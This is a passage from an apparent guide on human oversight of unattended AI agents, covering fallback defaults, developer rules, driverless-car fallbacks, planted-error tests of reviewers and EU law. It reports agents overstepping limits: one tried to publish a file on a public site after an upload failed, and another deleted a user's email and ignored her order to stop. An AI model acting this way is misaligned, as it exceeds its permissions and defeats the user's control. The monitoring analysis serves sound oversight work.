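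In Claude Code's auto mode, when an automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally tries something safer. But if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and returns to manual approval. When the agent is running without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the software ends the run. Anthropic describes these limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

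How often these limits stop an agent by mistake depends on how often the reviewer blocks harmless actions. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary work, the reviewer would check about 5,000 harmless actions before wrongly blocking 20. At the 19.8% rate that Ji and colleagues found with deliberately vague requests, it would check only about 100. A company whose unattended agents keep shutting down should therefore look first at how it words their tasks.

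Returning to manual approval is a sensible fallback only if the person then pays attention. She takes over at an unusually dangerous moment, and if she just clicks "approve", the software has replaced an automated reviewer that stops most dangerous commands with a human one who stops few. The approval screen should at least show her what the automated reviewer blocked and why. If she is away, the agent waits indefinitely for her approval, which may be fine for a coding project but not for an order with a deadline.

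Agents also invent their own fallbacks. Anthropic reports that when one of its agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the software asked the user what to do. A person might have waited for the drive to come back. An instruction to upload a file should therefore include what to do if the upload fails.

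### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for how their models should behave when they work alone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an agent and its user to agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the costs and side effects it may cause, and when it must stop to ask. In one example, before booking a business trip, an agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit and asks the user to confirm.

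Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. While it waits, the agent must stay within its scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Any agents it delegates to must work under the same limits and obey any order to stop.

Within the scope, the rules are looser. If the user's preferences remain unclear, the agent may make reasonable assumptions, but it should choose something acceptable under any plausible reading of them and prefer steps it can undo on its own. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, the agent should prepare for being shut down halfway, for instance by making a backup, doing a trial run, or recording what it has done and how to reverse it.

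Together, these rules amount to "proceed carefully" inside the scope and "hold" outside it or once time is up. For the wholesaler, the timer limits how long an agent can keep working unnoticed after the overseer has left. But it also stops harmless work, and the right length differs by task. An agent that corrects ledger entries could safely run all weekend, while one that places orders perhaps shouldn't run past the evening.

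OpenAI added these rules in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and mentions no change to them in its summary of the August 2026 revision. It acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models didn't yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgment. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and asks Claude to find ways to avoid this, such as getting a question to someone, or making its choices clear and reversible and carrying on with other work. It advises special caution before destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that point.

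Anthropic wants Claude to raise doubts about a task before starting it, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. If Claude departs from what its users want, it should choose the most cautious option, such as voicing a concern or declining to continue. But Anthropic also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and it counts unnecessary questions on simple tasks as a fault.

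This is closer to the calculation for the wholesaler, since it weighs the cost of waiting against the danger of the action. It is also harder to check, because two reasonable people may disagree about whether a step was destructive enough to justify waiting until Monday, whereas anyone can verify whether an agent stopped when its 24 hours were up. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave but can't guarantee it, so an overseer still needs limits that work when a model behaves differently.

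### When stopping is dangerous

Holding and cancelling are safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. A car in moving traffic can't wait for an answer, so engineers of driverless cars had to design fallbacks early on for when nobody answers. When a car can't continue its trip, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which is meant to bring it to a stable stop where a crash is unlikely. On some roads it stops on the hard shoulder, and on others it may just stop in its current lane with the hazard lights on.

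United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, combines this manoeuvre with a timer. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin the manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, normally slowing down gently enough for the traffic behind to react. The default is to keep driving briefly and then stop, because braking hard as soon as the driver fails to respond could cause a crash.

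A fallback can also be wrong for the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision. She was trapped underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

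Two years later, on 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

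Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose a remote team can answer 60 requests an hour and normally receives 40. If requests arrive at random, a car waits about three minutes on average. If a power cut raises requests to 120 an hour, the backlog grows by 60 every hour, and a car that asks for help after the first hour waits another hour for an answer. Planning for the average wait fails here because a single event makes many cars need help at once, which leaves no staff free to answer new requests.

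Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, it changed the default for one recognisable situation from hold to proceed. That seems reasonable for a manoeuvre the cars had already performed thousands of times, though each crossing without confirmation removes a chance for a person to notice an error.

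Agents in an office can run into both problems. If a supplier changes the format of its invoices, all the wholesaler's agents may start asking about it in the same hour, so the software should group identical questions and apply one answer to all of them. And if an agent stops halfway through moving the customer database to a new system, the shop may be unable to take orders. For a task like that, the company should decide in advance where the agent can safely stop, such as after each complete batch, and should keep the old system ready to use again.

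### When the agent forgets to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how an agent had deleted much of her email. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and had told it not to act until she approved. This had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. By her account, its size caused the software to condense the agent's record of the conversation to save space, and her instruction to wait was lost. When the agent began deleting messages, she used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

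Yue was right to make waiting the default, however long it took, because deleting email is hard to reverse and nothing was urgent. But the instruction to wait existed only as a sentence in the agent's working memory, and once that sentence was gone, the agent's default was to proceed. The trial on the small inbox couldn't have revealed this, because that inbox never filled the memory.

A reminder in the agent's standing instructions, which many systems reload regularly, would have been harder to lose, but it would still have depended on the agent obeying it. The reliable solution is to put the default in software that the agent can't change. Yue could have set the mail account to let the agent read and label messages but not delete them. Then, even if the agent had lost every instruction, it could not have done lasting damage.

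A message telling an agent to stop is one more instruction for the agent to read, and it may come too late or have no effect. An overseer also needs a control that cuts off the agent's access, and that she can reach from wherever she is likely to be.

The wholesaler could let the agent prepare large transfers but have the bank release each one only after the overseer approves it from her own account. The bank's software would cancel any transfer she hadn't approved within nine hours. The agent wouldn't need to be told to wait, because it couldn't send the money itself.

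## Testing whether the oversight works

Requiring approval at the bank stops large transfers from leaving without the overseer's consent, but she may still consent without reading them. The wholesaler's plans assume that she catches 80% of harmful actions, but nobody has measured whether she does. The wholesaler can test this, along with the agent's error rate, the defaults and the ranking of actions, while risking little real money.

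### Planting harmless errors

The wholesaler can test its overseer with harmless fake requests, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. Once a day, at a random moment, its software adds an invented payment to the overseer's queue, such as one to a supplier whose bank details supposedly changed last week. The request isn't connected to the bank, so if she approves it, no money moves and the software records a miss.

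The fakes should imitate the harm the company fears most, such as forged bank details or a duplicate invoice. The software should also add some unusual but harmless requests. A reviewer who rejects everything unusual would stop every fake, so the harmless requests are needed to measure how much good work she also blocks.

Suppose she stops 7 of 50 fakes, or 14%. Luck matters a lot in such a small sample, so the company needs a range as well as a rate. A formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 26%:

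interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate (0.14), n is the number of fakes (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The company mainly needs to know whether her catch rate is above 63%. Below that level, cancelling large payments is better than holding them for her.

| Fakes stopped | Catch rate | 95% interval | Default for large payments |
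|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 50 | 14% | 7% to 26% | Cancel |
| 28 of 200 | 14% | 10% to 19% | Cancel |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% | Unclear, so keep testing |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% | Hold for her review |

Fifty fakes are enough to give a clear result if her catch rate is very high or very low. Each one takes 12 minutes that she could have spent on three middling actions, so it costs $48, and the whole test costs $2,400. If her true catch rate is 14%, holding the ten daily payments for her approval loses about $4,900 a day compared with cancelling them, so the test would pay for itself on the first day the company acted on the result.

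### Whether attention declines

To test whether its reviewers get worse late in a session, as Anthropic's testers did, the company can have the software randomly assign each fake to early or late in the day and to a light or heavy queue. Every reviewer then gets fakes in all four conditions, so the late results don't come mainly from people who rush. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, a radiology paper, notes that detection falls faster when items arrive quickly, signals are faint and people have a lot to keep in mind. The company should therefore expect the worst results late on busy days.

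Detecting a decline takes more fakes than measuring a single rate. If the overseer stops 20 of 25 early fakes and 15 of 25 late ones, her measured catch rate has dropped by 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 45 points to a gain of five. With 100 fakes in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from a drop of 32 points to a drop of eight. At one fake a day, the larger test would take 200 working days, so a company with a single overseer can quickly detect only a steep decline. A company with several reviewers can pool their results. Even a rough measurement is a better basis for setting session length than the invented fatigue curve in Turan's simulation.

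### Test images at airports

Airports have tested security staff this way for at least two decades. Their system, called *threat image projection*, adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows her whether it was a test.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the test images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they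 found of the test images. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers and showing trends than for measuring the true catch rate, which is probably lower than the rate for planted errors.

Comparing individuals fairly takes many tests. With about 100 images per person, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between people's scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, so the wholesaler shouldn't discipline anyone based on a test with only 50 fakes.

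The tests also became less informative as scores rose. A reliability of 0.7 took 93 images per person in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because most screeners were scoring so high that their scores differed little. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images.

A planted error has to look genuine and appear in realistic surroundings. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search images from an airport's system. About one test image in six looked artificial, for instance because a weapon lay at an odd angle to everything around it, but this raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Easy surroundings mattered much more, since detection was about ten points lower when the researchers left out the simplest bags. A fraudster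 would choose a supplier with dozens of invoices and a plausible reason for changing banks, so the wholesaler should choose the same kind of supplier for its fakes.

### Deceiving staff and making them unusually alert

An overseer may resent her employer for trying to trick her. The company can tell her that it plants errors, but not when. Keeping the practice secret would be hard, because she would find out as soon as she reported a planted error. The screeners in the airport study knew that the system monitored them. The company can also promise that it will respond to poor results first by making screens clearer or sessions shorter.

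Another objection is that the tests themselves make the overseer more alert, which raises the catch rate they measure. One fake a day raises the harmful share of her high-stakes requests from 2% to about 11%, and people catch a larger share of what they are looking for when it is more common. If the company plants fakes for ten weeks and then stops, her catch rate may drop again.

If the company keeps planting test cases, the extra alertness they produce is a benefit. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, mixing in extra screens with known targets raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that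 feedback alone was not enough.

However, the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both a T and an O but the researchers planted only one of the letters, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that planted targets led people to look first at items that resembled them. If the wholesaler plants only forged bank details, its overseer may therefore get no better at noticing duplicate invoices. The company should vary the fakes, and reserve a few types for occasional use to measure how well she catches kinds of harm she hasn't practised on.

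Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who encounter threats only as test images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test. An overseer who stops a payment and then sees the message "not a test" may likewise release the payment. The software should not reveal whether a payment is a test until she has finished checking it.

Airports also use covert tests because projected images test only how well screeners read X-rays. The wholesaler could run a similar test by emailing a forged letter to its own invoice mailbox, after arranging for the bank to block the payment. This would test the agent, the automated reviewer and the overseer together.

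### The agent's own error rate

A company that looks only at finished work can mistake a good reviewer for a good agent. Azevedo calls this problem *masking* and measures it with two formulas:

corrected success = raw success + (1 − raw success) × catch rate

masking index = corrected success ÷ raw success

In his example, the agent gets 66.7% of tasks right and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The corrected success rate is 90%, so the index is 1.35, meaning the system looks 35% better than the agent alone. In his simulations, a policy that based agents' authority on corrected results gave them 36% too much authority.

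The index is less useful for an agent that is nearly always right. The wholesaler's high-stakes actions are harmless 98% of the time before review and 99.6% after it, which gives an index of only 1.016. The error rates show the effect of review more clearly, because review cuts the share of harmful actions fivefold, from 2% to 0.4%. If the agent got worse and 4% of its proposals were harmful, the corrected success rate would fall only from 99.6% to 99.2%, but the expected loss after review would double, from $2,000 to $4,000 a day.

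To measure raw success, the software must save each proposal before anyone changes it, and somebody must judge a sample of those originals. Counting the overseer's rejections isn't enough, because she misses some errors. Suppose she stops four harmful payments out of 250. If planted errors show that she catches 80%, about five were harmful, or 2%. If she catches only 14%, about 29 were harmful, or 11%. Four cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the example shows why the company needs to know her catch rate to judge the agent.

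Masking also matters when one agent's work feeds into another's. Azevedo reconstructed a software workflow in which the code-review stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after. He recommends improving that stage before adding more checks at the end, because the later stages depend on its output.

### Rehearsing an absence

The overseer will be ill at some point, and the company can test beforehand how well its defaults work without her. It takes her off duty for an hour, then an afternoon, then a whole day. A colleague stands by to stop the agents if losses reach an agreed limit, but otherwise does not intervene.

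The company should work out in advance what it expects to happen. The overseer normally reviews ten large payments and 30 middling actions a day. If the software holds all of them, 40 requests will be waiting by evening, and they will take 240 minutes to review. New requests already fill the 240 minutes she has each day, so she would never catch up unless some of the old ones expired, someone helped or she worked longer. If the timers work and all 40 expire, the backlog disappears, but the company loses the roughly $2,300 that prompt reviews would have been worth.

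During the drill, the software should record how many requests are waiting each hour, how long the oldest has waited, and which actions went ahead without a human decision. Someone should also check whether any agent tried another route when it got no answer. The company can plant some fake payments, because on most days none of the large payments is harmful, so the day's actual losses are weak evidence of whether the default works. If any fake payment reaches the final step before the bank, the default has failed.

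Gaube and colleagues list what people need before they can intervene, including authority, skill and an accurate picture of the situation. A drill can test all of these. While the overseer is away, the company asks her deputy to stop one agent and times how long it takes. This may show that the deputy doesn't have the password. When the overseer returns, the company can also time how long she takes to work out what happened in her absence. It should repeat the drill with a sudden burst of requests, since a test on a quiet day is little guide to how people will cope when every agent needs help at once.

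### Sampling what nobody reviews

Planted payments test the review of actions that reach the overseer, but they don't show whether the right actions reach her. The daily sample of 20 routine actions helps check this, and the company should also sample the actions that an automated reviewer approved. The software should choose the samples, because people tend to pick cases that look interesting. Whoever checks an action should rate its stakes before seeing its official class.

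If a sample of n actions contains no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that the true mistake rate is below about 3/n. If the overseer instead finds three high-stakes actions among 600 that the software had classed as routine, the estimated rate is 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 1.5%. If the software classes 900 actions a day as routine, about two to 13 of them would be misclassified.

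The company can also test the ranking by planting a change of bank details labelled as a routine ledger correction. If the software lets it through as routine, the company has found the gap without waiting for it to turn up in a sample.

### Warning signs

Some signs of poor review are visible in ordinary records. They are a reason to run a test, but can't replace one.

| Sign | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
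|---|---|---|
| Approvals near 100% | The reviewer may be clicking through | The agent may rarely propose anything harmful |
| Decisions faster than reading allows | She can't have read the whole request | She may have checked the one detail that mattered |
| A growing number of rules that let actions skip review | Fewer actions get human attention | The rules may be narrow and cover only safe actions |
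| Months without an incident | Losses have been rare or unnoticed | Review may have had nothing to do with it |

An approval rate becomes informative when the company knows roughly how often the agent errs. If 2% of large payments are harmful and the overseer catches 80% of those, she should reject about one large payment in 62. The chance that she would approve 186 in a row is 5%. If she does, either she is missing harmful payments or the agent is better than the company thought, and the company can plant errors to find out which.

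The time a reviewer takes is good evidence of their attention only when it is extremely short. At 250 words a minute, a 100-word request takes 24 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in three seconds hasn't read it all. But Yan's participants blocked most of the overreaching actions while spending about eight seconds on each decision, and a slow reviewer may have been on the phone.

According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code users who had written a rule allowing certain system commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. To judge such rules, a company should look at the actions they let through.

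### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

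These duties don't apply yet. According to a Council of the EU document, most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as education and justice. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a product under EU safety law, such as some medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

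Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices probably isn't high-risk, while one that decides who gets a place on a training course could be. They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely without people. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate. A company could give its overseer a clear screen and a working stop button, and she could still miss most harmful actions. The company therefore has good reason to run these tests whether or not the law applies to it.

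### Widening or narrowing an agent's freedom

Before the company sees the test results, it should decide what it will change in response to each possible result, or it will be tempted to explain away the bad ones. It should also give an agent more freedom for one type of action at a time, based on the agent's raw error rate.

For middling actions, a review costs $6 and prevents 80% of the expected loss, so it stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.375% of the actions are harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is below this, the overseer would have to review about 1,000 actions without finding a harmful one, allowing for the fifth of harmful actions that she misses. At 30 reviews a day, this takes about seven weeks. The company could then let these actions proceed without routine review, but keep checking a random sample.

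For large payments, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.045%. Showing that the agent is below it would take about 8,300 payments without a harmful one, or more than three years of the overseer's work. A clean record over a few months therefore can't justify letting the agent make large payments alone. The company would do better to reduce the possible loss, for example by letting the agent alone pay up to $500 to suppliers whose bank details haven't changed for a year.

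Restricting an agent's permissions should take less evidence than expanding them, because a mistaken restriction usually causes some delay, while a mistaken permission can lose $50,000. If the overseer stops only 7 of 50 fake payments, the agent should lose its permission to prepare large payments until she has better evidence on her screen and passes a new test. If a planted payment gets past the default during a drill, the company should fix the software before it leaves the agents unattended again. If the raw error rate rises, the company should restrict the agent even if the corrected results still look good. When a result is unclear, the company should leave the agent's permissions as they are and plant more errors.

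Test results also go out of date. A new model, tool, reviewer or approval screen can change how often the agent makes mistakes or how many of them people catch. Each extra permission should therefore expire on a set date unless new tests support it.
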